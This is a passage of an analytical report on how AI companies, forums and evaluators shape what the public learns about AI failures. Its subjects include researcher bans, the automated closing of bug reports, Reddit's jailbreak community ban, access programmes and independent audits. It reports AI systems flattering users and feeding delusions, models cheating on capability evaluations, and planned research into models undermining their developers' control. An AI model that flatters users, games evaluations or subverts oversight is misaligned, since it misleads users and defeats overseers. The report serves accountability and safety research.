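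2/7 ≈ 29%

About 29 people could then sincerely believe they lost their accounts for speaking out. log4j's two-day gap and OpenAI's admission of a mistake both fit this pattern.

Boucher's ban is harder to attribute to chance. His Medium post had been public for about two weeks. If the company had banned him on a random day in that period, the chance of it being the day after The Debrief's story would have been about one in fifteen. However, The Debrief had just run a series of tests with his help, and if any of them went through his account, a burst of nude images could have triggered a filter. Southen was also testing heavily on the day he posted his first results. People tend to test and publish at about the same time, so bans triggered only by testing will look like reprisals for publishing.

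Even if Midjourney's staff acted because they read the story, they may only have been enforcing the rule against nudity after learning that someone had broken it. Distinguishing this from retaliation would require checking how Midjourney treated users who generated the same images and told nobody, and only the company has those records. If it left most of those users alone, it probably objected to publication.

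Companies have some good reasons not to discuss individual bans with reporters. An explanation can reveal private information about the user, and details of what triggered a filter help other people evade it. Privacy is a poor reason for refusing to explain a ban to the banned user. Boucher cited Canadian privacy law when he asked Midjourney for his data and the reason for his ban, and he had received no reply when The Debrief published its follow-up.

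The published cases also can't show how common wrongful bans are, because nobody outside the companies knows how many people do this kind of work without losing their accounts. Five wrongful bans would be alarming among 50 testers but barely noticeable among 50,000. The people who come forward aren't typical either. Someone whose appeal succeeds in an hour may never mention it, while someone caught planning a real attack has a strong reason to claim to be a researcher. log4j had enough followers that the ban became international news before OpenAI reversed it. A user with a dozen followers might have waited much longer than 11 days, or never got the account back.

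### What the bans cost

No ban in these cases clearly prevented a finding from appearing. Southen, Boucher and log4j had published before they lost their accounts. The newspaper's evidence was in court, and Russo's report got the dataset taken down.

This is partly because of how such cases come to light. A reporter can write about a banned researcher who has already shown the public a flaw, but someone who loses an account halfway through a study has only partial results and a complaint. They could still say what they were measuring and how far they had got, and a few such reports would be better evidence of suppression than many more cases like Southen's. Some of the unnamed suspensions that Longpre and colleagues mention may have happened mid-study, but the paper doesn't describe them.

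The bans made it harder to follow up on the original findings. Southen lost his history on the service, and Boucher had to ask for access to images he had made there. A researcher who hasn't saved every output may be unable to answer a critic who doubts the original result. Boucher also gave up checking whether Midjourney had fixed the flaw. He feared opening a second account to test it would break the US law against getting around digital locks, and he was "extremely reluctant" to do similar work on any other company's system. The Daily Dot made one such check soon after his ban, but a few prompts by a journalist can't establish how often the flaw occurs or whether it returns in a later version.

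Boucher's statement to the Copyright Office comes closest to describing a finding that went unpublished. He wrote that he would not have gone ahead with publication if he had known about the legal risk. He was arguing for a change in the law, so he had a reason to emphasise its effects, and the threat he describes is a lawsuit rather than a ban. But his account is specific and believable. If he had kept quiet, the public would have had to wait for another user to report images that Midjourney asked its users to delete.

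## How forum rules and community bans affect what users report

Most people who notice a fault in a chatbot report it, if at all, in an online post, and whoever runs the site decides whether the post stays up. AI companies run their own developer forums and issue trackers (public lists of bug reports). Volunteers moderate Reddit's communities, called subreddits. The owners of general platforms such as Reddit, X and Discord set rules for all users and can close whole communities.

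### Posting on a company's own forum

The *Guidelines* for OpenAI's online communities allow the company to remove content "at will and without notice". Google's *Community forums Guidelines* for its Developer Program go slightly further, allowing moderators to remove any content or account "for any reason at any time". Clauses this broad are common on forums and reveal little about what moderators actually remove.

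In their forum guidelines, neither OpenAI nor Google bans posts about jailbreaks or tells users to send safety reports to a private form. OpenAI allows people to post offensive prompts and outputs if they add a warning. Google, whose guidelines cover products such as Google Cloud and Workspace, forbids members to use generative AI to create and post "harmful, dangerous or offensive content". Google probably meant to prevent spam, but the wording could also cover a user who quotes a dangerous answer from a Google model as evidence.

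Google also asks members to avoid "opinion-based posts" and keep to objective, solution-focused content. This rule suits a question about an error message but is harder to apply to a complaint that a model has become too flattering, which is a matter of judgment until somebody measures it.

New members of OpenAI's developer forum can't post links. According to *Read this before posting a new question*, a notice on the forum, they gain that ability after opening five topics, reading 30 posts and spending ten minutes reading, which takes about 12 minutes in all. This short wait is a reasonable way to keep out spam, but someone who joins to report a bad answer can't immediately include a share link to the chat as proof. The security tester rfrisch ran into the same restriction when trying to link to a professional profile while contesting a warning.

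It has also been unclear whether complaints about ChatGPT belong on the forum. The notice now says that bug reports and feedback about ChatGPT are welcome in the appropriate category, but older advice further down the page describes a bot that hides such posts and sends their writers to OpenAI's Discord server. In a thread titled *Why is OpenAI Community quietly unlisting legitimate technical feedback?*, an automated reply told the poster that the question looked off-topic and that the ChatGPT team "doesn't monitor this forum". The poster could ask for a review, but a user who got that reply might reasonably conclude that nobody at OpenAI would read the complaint, and many wouldn't repost it elsewhere.

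OpenAI also refuses to handle account appeals on the public forum because they involve private details. Users still appeal in public, as rfrisch did over the warning and a suspended developer did on Google's AI forum in *Account suspended for local Python harness connecting to Ollama via API*.

The rules don't show how often moderators remove posts about model failures. The *jailbreak* tag page on OpenAI's forum listed two topics, both last active in March 2024, and one was a complaint that a model had refused to work with copyrighted material. Moderators may have removed others, but it's at least as likely that people who jailbreak models for fun prefer to discuss it on sites OpenAI doesn't run.

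### Automatic closing on an issue tracker

Anthropic takes bug reports for Claude Code on GitHub. By March 14, 2026, users had filed 32,769 reports in about 13 months and were adding roughly 2,000 a week, according to *Claude Code Issue Tracker* (azkore, 2026). Claude researched and wrote that analysis at a user's request, so the interpretation deserves some caution, but anyone can check the counts on GitHub.

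Anthropic uses bots to manage the flood. A report can go through the following steps without any employee reading it:

1. A bot compares the new report with existing ones and lists possible duplicates.
2. Three days later, another bot closes the report unless its author has objected by giving the list a thumbs-down.
3. Seven days after that, a third bot locks the report, so nobody can add a comment.
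4. If the fault persists, users have to file a new report, and the first bot may match it to the locked one.

Another bot marks a report as stale after 14 days without activity and closes it 14 days later. Reports with at least ten thumbs-up are exempt. Azkore estimates that bots account for between 49% and 71% of the 26,792 closures. The lower figure includes only reports with a "duplicate" or "stale" label.

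The analysis follows one fault through this system. Claude Code let users name a session, but the name disappeared from the menu after a few more exchanges. Users filed at least 12 reports about this and related faults from January 8 onwards. They worked out that the tool looked for the name only near the end of a file, and proposed several fixes. By mid-March, no known Anthropic employee had replied to any of the 12. Four had been closed as duplicates and one as stale. An engineer did answer a broader report about lost sessions and promised to raise it with the team.

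Azkore argues that the volume of reports can't explain this silence, and that Anthropic gave the fault a low priority. That may be true, but a vanishing session name is only a nuisance, and a company with thousands of open bugs could sensibly rank it near the bottom. Anthropic may also have been working on it privately.

Anyone can still read the closed reports, and the users' diagnosis stayed public throughout. But comments and votes are scattered over a dozen pages, so the fault looks smaller on each page than it is. This matters most for a fault that affects few people, because its reports are unlikely to collect ten thumbs-up within a month.

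Some closures were mistakes. In a note on a change to the tracker's code, Anthropic acknowledged that a script had closed reports even after users had responded to the expiry warning, and it then fixed the script. The maintainers of Next.js, a popular tool for building websites, used a much gentler system, waiting two years, and later 18 months, before treating a report as stale. They still "closed some reports we should have kept", and concluded that inactivity was a poor test of whether a bug still mattered.

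### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

These effects matter more if companies learn things from public complaints that they wouldn't have found themselves. In two cases from 2025, the companies published enough to partly show whether they did.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided this behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the old version on Monday.

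OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for flattery, and the company released the update anyway. It then spent two days monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback.

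In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this". That suggests the complaints helped, but the company doesn't distinguish public posts from messages sent to it privately, or say what it would have done otherwise. Even without the complaints, it might have noticed the problem from its own data a few days later.

One kind of private feedback probably made ChatGPT's flattery worse. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and it believes this weakened the signal that had been holding flattery in check. People sometimes click thumbs-up on an answer because it agrees with them. A user who posts that ChatGPT praised a terrible idea gives the company information that a rating can't convey, and may be describing an answer that other users would have rated highly.

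A forum that hid posts about ChatGPT would have been a poor place to complain about the model's flattery. If OpenAI's bot was already hiding those posts that April, it would have sent the user to Discord. This hardly mattered, because the flattery was widespread and ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had plenty of other places to complain.

### Claude's faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic took longer to find its problem. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a bug introduced on August 5 sent about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Two more bugs followed on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other interfered with how the model chose its next word. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the first bug much more common, and two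 days later the bug peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Online complaints jumped on August 29, the same day as a traffic change at Anthropic. The company had no good way to link complaints to changes in its own systems, and staff didn't immediately connect these with the traffic change. The first fixes came between September 2 and 4. On September 9, in a notice titled *Model output quality*, Anthropic said it was grateful for "detailed community reports that helped us identify and isolate these bugs".

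This is a more specific acknowledgment than OpenAI's. Users had noticed a problem that the company's tests had missed, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and still finishes the task. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, a post on his programming blog, highlighted the company's statement that its privacy controls limit when engineers can look at conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. Users who publish transcripts therefore give engineers access to conversations they might otherwise be unable to see.

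But the jump in complaints came 24 days after the first bug appeared, just before it became 20 times as common. Public posts seem better at revealing a fault that suddenly affects many people than one that affects fewer than one request in a hundred.

The complaints also contradicted each other, for reasons that no moderator could have known. Around 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request sent to the wrong server, and once this happened, their next requests tended to go there too. For Sonnet 4, at most 0.18% of requests through Amazon's cloud service were affected, and the figure for Google's was below 0.0004%. One user could therefore have received repeated bad responses while another tried the same prompt and found nothing wrong. Both reports would have been accurate, but a moderator who required proof that others could reproduce might have removed the complaint.

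Neither company has said which sites the useful reports came from, or whether moderators had gathered them into a single thread. So the two cases support the claim that public complaints can help a company find a fault, but they don't show whether moderation made this easier or harder.

### The moderators' side

Moderators handle far more posts than these cases suggest. Reddit users wrote 2.2 billion posts and comments between July and December 2025. Volunteer moderators removed over 81 million of them, nearly 4%, and automated tools handled more than two-thirds of those removals. The removals include posts that broke no site-wide rule but were off-topic or badly formatted. Reddit doesn't publish a separate figure for posts about AI failures.

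The most common reason for removing a complaint about a model is that it duplicates others. When Claude slows down or becomes forgetful, hundreds of people may post about it on the same day, which can push everything else off the front page. A moderator who moves these posts into one thread makes the community readable again and may help investigators by collecting the complaints in chronological order. But fewer casual readers see the thread, and a journalist glancing at the front page may not realise that anything is wrong.

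The usefulness of the reports would depend largely on what the moderator asks people to include. In the Claude case, the date, the model and the service used to access it would have been very useful, because the faults differed on all three. Without those details, a thread of several hundred comments saying that Claude had become stupid would have been nearly useless, even if well organized.

Moderators also have reason to doubt many complaints. During an earlier wave of complaints in August 2024, Anthropic said in a statement, which Willison reproduced on his blog, that its initial investigation had found no widespread problem and that it hadn't changed the model or the system that runs it. A moderator who read this could reasonably, but wrongly, have dismissed a similar wave in 2025 as a false alarm.

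Users can also correctly notice a problem but misidentify its cause. In the spring of 2026, many believed that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude to save money or free up computing power for its Mythos model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Anthropic denied this, though it had knowingly lowered Claude Code's default reasoning that March. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic made the change "quietly", while Anthropic says in its later explanation that it told users the reason in a message inside the product.

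The same explanation describes a real fault that several weeks of internal testing had missed. On April 16 Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its final answers under 100 words unless a task needed more. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop in performance on one of them, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days. Someone who complained during those four days would have had very little chance of proving the fault to a sceptical moderator. In both years, it would have been reasonable for moderators to remove accusations about motives but leave up descriptions of what the tool did.

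Moderators remove some posts for the sake of other members. The moderators of r/accelerate, a subreddit for enthusiasts of rapid AI progress, announced that they had been quietly banning people who believed they had "made some sort of incredible discovery or created a god or become a god". They blamed chatbots that flatter unstable users, according to 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*. It's easy to sympathise with volunteers who joined to talk about technology and had no training in handling delusions.

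Those posts were also evidence of a serious behavioural flaw, the same one that affected Allan Brooks. The people writing them couldn't report it as a flaw because they believed what the chatbot had told them. While the moderators kept the bans quiet, each removed post made the problem slightly less visible. When they announced the bans and described the pattern, they told the public more than the separate posts had. They could also have published how many people they had banned and which chatbots those people had used, without naming anyone.

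Working jailbreaks are harder to moderate because anyone who reads one can try it. A moderator could ask members to describe what the model did and leave out the prompt. But then other members couldn't confirm the finding, and developers who read forums to find gaps in their safeguards would learn much less.

### Reddit's ban of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

In December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the largest known community of this kind, with over 229,000 members. Reddit posted a notice that the community had violated Rule 8. PiunikaWeb, the main source for the ban, reported that a user on X said the community had received no warning. Its article includes no statement from Reddit beyond the notice.

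Rule 8 doesn't clearly cover jailbreaks. For years, Reddit's wording told users not to "break the site" or do anything that "interferes with normal use of Reddit", and getting ChatGPT to write something forbidden doesn't obviously interfere with Reddit. In 2026 Reddit published a more detailed version, which it said clarified the rule without changing its spirit. The new version covers unregistered bots, unauthorised scraping and automated mass account creation, but doesn't mention jailbreaks.

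The community may have broken the rule in a way outsiders couldn't see, such as by using automated accounts. Some users suspected that Reddit was protecting its agreements to supply data to companies such as OpenAI, but PiunikaWeb presents this as speculation. PiunikaWeb also suggested there was a "coordinated effort" by several platforms, because X had just announced its own clause against jailbreaking. Its only evidence is the timing, and the two companies could easily have reached similar decisions separately.

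Reddit's own statistics show how unusual the case was. Of the communities it banned in the second half of 2025, it banned 76.7% for spam, and 98.4% of the rest were largely a matter of communities that had no active moderators. The share left for every other reason is

(1 − 0.767) × (1 − 0.984) ≈ 0.4%

r/ChatGPTJailbreak belongs to this small group unless Reddit counted it as spam or as unmoderated. The decision affected many people, and Reddit could easily have explained it in a sentence or two.

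Reddit had given reasons for prominent bans before. When it closed five groups in June 2015, its chief executive, Ellen Pao, and other executives announced on the site that the closures were part of an effort to curb harassment (Roberts, 2015, *Reddit bans groups over harassment, raising questions of censorship*). In June 2020 it banned r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and about 2,000 other communities, saying that r/The_Donald had hosted and upvoted more rule-breaking content than average (Vanian, 2020, *Reddit bans r/The_Donald as it updates its policies about hate speech*).

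Those bans are a poor guide to the effects of this one, though. They were meant to reduce abuse of other people, so it makes sense to judge them by whether members stopped posting, moved elsewhere or behaved better afterwards. A jailbreaking community can also produce useful information. Even if its members stopped posting jailbreaks entirely, that could mean less misuse, fewer discovered flaws, or both.

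Many members seem to have continued elsewhere. PiunikaWeb reported that displaced users were filling Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, where no single owner could remove them. A determined attacker can join a Discord server in a minute, but a journalist, or a parent wondering whether a chatbot's safeguards work, is much less likely to find it because conversations there don't normally appear in web searches. The ban may therefore have hidden the jailbreaks more from casual readers than from people who wanted to use them.

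Keeping casual readers away has some value, because most people who would misuse a prompt they stumbled upon aren't determined attackers, and Reddit had made such prompts very easy to find. But developers also lose something, because fewer people will come across jailbreaks if the discussion is invitation-only. Anthropic, for example, accepts reports of some universal jailbreaks found on public forums.

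When a forum is banned, researchers who collect jailbreaks from public sites lose the replies as well as the prompts. Replies show when a jailbreak stopped working, which models it worked on and whether anyone else managed to repeat it. A prompt copied to a new server usually arrives without that history. Researchers who saved the old discussions still have it, but Reddit's clarified Rule 8 makes such archives harder to build and keep. The rule forbids collecting data without permission and bars apps from storing posts after their writers delete them.

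Closing a community can also create a false trend. Suppose people post 1,000 jailbreaks a month on Reddit, 600 of them in one community. Reddit bans that community, and half of its activity moves to Discord while the other half stops. People now post 700 jailbreaks a month, a fall of 30%. A researcher who collects only from Reddit finds 400 and records a fall of 60%. If a developer released a new safeguard that month, the researcher might mistakenly credit it with the whole decline.

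## Access programmes for outside testers, and who is left out

AI companies sometimes let outside testers do things that their rules otherwise forbid. These testers have less reason to fear a ban and often see more than the public can. But the company chooses the testers and sets conditions, which may cover what they can test and when they can publish.

### Verified users

A *trusted-access programme* loosens a model's restrictions for users the company has verified. It is an obvious remedy for mistakes like the Codex bans, in which OpenAI's filters apparently flagged legitimate reverse engineering as an attack.

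By April 2026, OpenAI was focusing less on restricting what its models could do and more on checking who used them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It planned to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* lists security education, defensive programming and responsible vulnerability research among the approved uses. A more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, went first to a smaller group of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers.

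Anthropic started with fewer users. In April it gave its strongest model to a small group of organisations, as it recounts in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). It has since expanded a separate scheme, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* divides into three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
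|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, checking whether a vulnerability is real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, but demand is causing delays |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on power grids or interbank transfer systems | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

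Individuals need a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic lets rejected applicants keep using its public models and reapply after seven days, so a failed application is much less serious than a ban. The company can also narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

These tiers suit a lone bug hunter better than a lone consultant. Someone like rfrisch, who builds red-teaming tools, would probably need Anthropic's Red Team Access, which individuals can't get. Work for customers also requires separate approval. A one-person firm might qualify if it had recently been credited in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Without that or a similar credential, a small firm needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old.

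A more basic limitation of the programmes as a remedy for unreported AI failures is that they let people use a model to test *other* software. Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full to verified users, as OpenAI's does to users of *Trusted Access for Cyber*. A verified user can get Claude's help attacking their own company's website but has no permission to jailbreak Claude. OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" presumably still applies too. Neither programme helps a psychologist who wants to know whether a chatbot encourages delusions.

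Access programmes may still prevent some wrongful bans, and a researcher who keeps an account can keep reporting faults they find during ordinary work. But participants are monitored more closely. Anthropic generally requires them to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, though it exempts some organisations. Most security professionals can probably accept that, but a researcher writing a critical paper about Anthropic might not want to.

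### Testing a model before release

Invited testers get much more direct access to the model. SecureBio, an organisation that evaluates biological risks from AI, tests models before release in a form as close as possible to the one the public will use. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to find out what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards.

This is the strongest case for vetting. Nobody can run that test on a closed model from an ordinary account, and a company would be reckless to offer an unprotected model to everyone who asked. If companies had to treat all applicants equally, they might not offer this kind of access to anyone.

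A vetted tester can still control its own report. Under its principles for model assessment, SecureBio keeps control of its methods, analysis and public write-up. The developer sees the report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but can't hide poor results. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. It has published its own reports on pre-release tests, including one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. However, it promises future reports only "when necessary and helpful", so some tests may not produce one.

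FAR.AI, which also does paid work for AI developers, limits its income from for-profit developers to 10% of its annual revenue. In *We are committed to transparency*, it says it may withhold a finding to prevent a clear safety harm, such as exposing a vulnerability before anyone has patched it, but not to protect a company from its competitors. It has also turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. An evaluator that got most of its income from one large developer would find it much harder to refuse such contracts.

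### OpenAI's embedded assessors

According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the leaders of several AI companies promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access to the training, testing and deployment of their models. OpenAI named its first four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire.

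Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task). In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it says it will report what it learns to OpenAI and the public.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. They will examine whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. If all six work full time, the project will involve 24 person-months of research, much of it on systems that customers cannot access.

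OpenAI also agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This is valuable because, if Apollo reports that it found no subversion during training, readers need to know whether it searched all the training records or only the ones OpenAI selected.

The assessors may have to wait before publishing. OpenAI's protocols provide for a responsible disclosure period, and the company wants time to fix problems before they are made public, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay would be hard to justify if assessors found that one of OpenAI's safety tests doesn't work, since an attacker may gain little from knowing that, while customers may be relying on the test.

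Many safety researchers told NPR that the pilot falls far short of what OpenAI promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the pilot with chief executive Sam Altman's earlier offer of "employee level" access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to run the pilot, but he agreed that it didn't meet Altman's pledge.

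Six weeks on site is much less than an employee gets, but far more than any of the testers described in earlier sections had. Transluce announced its pilot on November 13, and its findings will be the first real test of how much the arrangement lets assessors say in public.

### What AEF-1 requires

Several of these evaluators work to a common standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published it in December 2025. Transluce founded the forum and chairs it, according to its *Governance* page. Some of the clauses matter most for what reaches the public:

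- Under section 2.2, the company whose system is being tested must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Under section 2.4, the evaluator has to disclose potential conflicts of interest. These include a competitor's shares in the evaluator, and staff who also work for the company or a direct competitor.
- Under requirement 5.4, the evaluator has to publish and follow a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities it finds. Transluce designed its own disclosure policy to be consistent with this.

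SecureBio helped write the AEF-1 standard and has adopted it. It says it meets the standard in part by controlling its own reports and refusing any payment that depends on the results. METR has used the AEF-1 checklist in published assessments.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman sharply criticises the standard because the checklist asks only whether staff "simultaneously" work for the company. Someone who left the company last month or is waiting for a job offer can therefore answer no. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

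Bak-Coleman gives two examples. When METR assessed Anthropic before the company's stock-market listing, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. He links to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR apparently told readers about the talks even though the checklist didn't require it. That makes the case look less like concealment, but it shows that the checklist's employment question is too narrow. In the other example, a researcher who had joined METR from OpenAI contributed to a report that evaluated OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't mention the previous job.

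Bak-Coleman also objects that section 2.2 of AEF-1 covers control by the company under test but not by its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

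Questions about recent jobs and pending offers would be easy to add. A ban on evaluators with such ties would have a bigger drawback, because many of the people who understand these systems well have worked for the companies that build them. As a compromise, American heart associations writing treatment guidelines let panel members with ties to a competing drug maker join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

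### The next invitation

A company can influence what an evaluator writes without owning or threatening it, because the company can decide not to invite it back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address this problem.

The incentive can be large. Suppose an evaluator has a probability p of being invited back after each test, and never returns once the company drops it. The expected number of further invitations is

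p / (1 − p)

If an evaluator has a 90% chance of being invited back after each evaluation, it can expect nine more evaluations on average. If one harsh report permanently lowers that chance to 60%, it can expect only 1.5. An honest evaluator might conclude that softening a sentence in this report is worth it to keep about seven more chances to examine the company's models.

None of this proves that invited testers soften their findings. Bak-Coleman illustrates the danger with an invented story, and his real examples show conflicts of interest rather than altered conclusions. Comparing what invited and uninvited testers found in the same model would provide good evidence, though the two groups often have access to different versions. Invited testers also have a reputation to protect, since other companies and the public will trust their reports less if they miss or play down a serious fault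 that outsiders later find.

Some safeguards can make evaluators less concerned about being invited back. In the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked AI companies to use several evaluators and let them say publicly where they disagree. An evaluator that left out a serious problem would then risk being contradicted. The signatories also asked that evaluators have full editorial control and no other significant business with the companies.

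The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by "company-selected vendors". It proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and provide funding. This could considerably weaken evaluators' financial incentive to please the companies, but they would still need access. A company forced to accept an unwelcome tester could still be slow to provide records.

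Some restrictions serve a real purpose, because a stolen copy of a leading model would be a disaster for the company and possibly for others. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists confidentiality agreements, limits on taking copies off site, and rules for storing or deleting evaluators' notes. But it also warns that too much control over notes and records could undermine an assessment's independence. An evaluator who has to leave all notes behind may later struggle to defend a disputed finding.

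### Who doesn't get in

Some applicants, like the researchers without OpenAI connections whom Longpre and colleagues described, may never hear back. This can be worse than being rejected, because a rejected researcher knows to redesign the study or try another company.

Wealthier institutions also have an advantage. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes AI auditing as fragmented and concentrated in well-resourced places. It cites research finding that people from the Global South are consistently underrepresented among evaluators of AI's social effects. If few evaluators speak Hausa or Bengali, the public record will probably include too few of the failures in those languages, even if every evaluator publishes everything they find.

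Access programmes can also leave people out through their choice of subjects. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns that a badly designed system could neglect "the AI harms that most impact people". OpenAI's four assessors will concentrate on alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which are important and hard to study from outside. But someone who wants to know how often ChatGPT invents court cases will probably have to find out without the assessors' help.

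Researchers without an invitation can study downloadable models instead. This greatly helps science, but it moves attention away from the products most people use. Some findings carry over, such as an attack that works on models from several companies. Others don't, because nobody can download the filters and hidden instructions around ChatGPT. A parent may therefore learn more about a child's chatbot from one modest study of it than from a dozen excellent papers on a model that few people use.

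### Contests and government tests

Open contests let people test models without proving that they are researchers. Gray Swan, a security start-up, relaunched its contests in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. A hobbyist with a clever idea can do well even if no company would have replied to their email. However, the organisers decide which systems people can attack and what counts as success. Contests are also much more useful for finding out whether a model can be broken than how often it fails in normal use.

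At least one government tester has published unwelcome results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. A model can appear to complete a difficult task by exploiting a flaw in the test. AISI doesn't depend on AI companies for its income, which makes publication easier, though it may still want their cooperation for the next test.

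### Mandatory audits

OpenAI accepted embedded assessors voluntarily, although it presents them as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord, according to Mowshowitz. Outside audits may become compulsory. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to require them.

It is unclear whether the public would see the auditors' findings. Financial auditors usually publish a short opinion and keep their working papers private. If AI auditors did the same, people might learn that a company's controls were adequate without learning about any of its models' failures. Such audits could still make the models safer, but they would add little to the public record. A clean opinion might also make it harder for an outsider with a worrying transcript to be taken seriously.

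Lawmakers could require auditors to publish their main findings, the access they had and anything the company refused to show them. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure access produces useful results, and a company's refusals would be among the most useful things an auditor could report.

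## Safe-harbour proposals and the law

Most people who test AI models do so through ordinary accounts rather than as auditors or invited assessors. Safe harbours are meant to assure these people in advance that nobody will sue, prosecute or ban them for a careful test. How much protection they need depends first on which laws they might be breaking.

### What a tester could face in court

In the United States, three kinds of law could apply. The first is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has. Companies can sue under it, and prosecutors can bring charges. Someone with a ChatGPT account has permission to use ChatGPT, but it's less clear whether tricking it into a forbidden answer exceeds that permission. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court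 held that people exceed their access only when they reach parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but it left open whether a contract alone can put something off limits. Longpre and colleagues think an AI company could use the CFAA to sue someone who accessed its model in an unintended way, though they acknowledge that the analysis is complicated.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The usual example is breaking the encryption on a DVD, but the section also covers software, which is copyrighted too. Violators can be sued, but they can be prosecuted only if they acted wilfully and for commercial gain.

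The third risk is a claim for breach of contract over the terms of service. This is the easiest breach to prove, but it isn't a crime, and a company would usually have to show that the test caused it a loss before it could recover much money.

In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Its definition covers people who test for, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. This would probably include someone who shows that a hidden instruction can make an AI agent leak a customer's emails, but it might not include someone who measures how often a chatbot flatters its users. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bounty platform HackerOne, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according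 to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Her company had asked the department for further guidance.

The policy is also only about federal criminal charges under one law. An AI company can still sue.

### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from Section 1201. Security researchers already have one. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to cover research into bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research, and a group of academics that included Longpre then asked the Office to widen the proposed exemption to "trustworthiness" research on all kinds of harmful output.

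The Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, but mostly because it thought testers didn't need one. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) goes through the usual techniques and finds that Section 1201 probably doesn't forbid any of them:

| Technique | Why it probably isn't circumvention |
|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban | The tester logs in with valid credentials, which doesn't bypass the login system |
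| Getting around limits on the number of prompts | Pausing between prompts complies with the limit, and changing internet addresses doesn't appear to defeat an effective access control |
| Jailbreak prompts | The system processes them like other prompts, and the safeguards don't control access to a copyrighted work |
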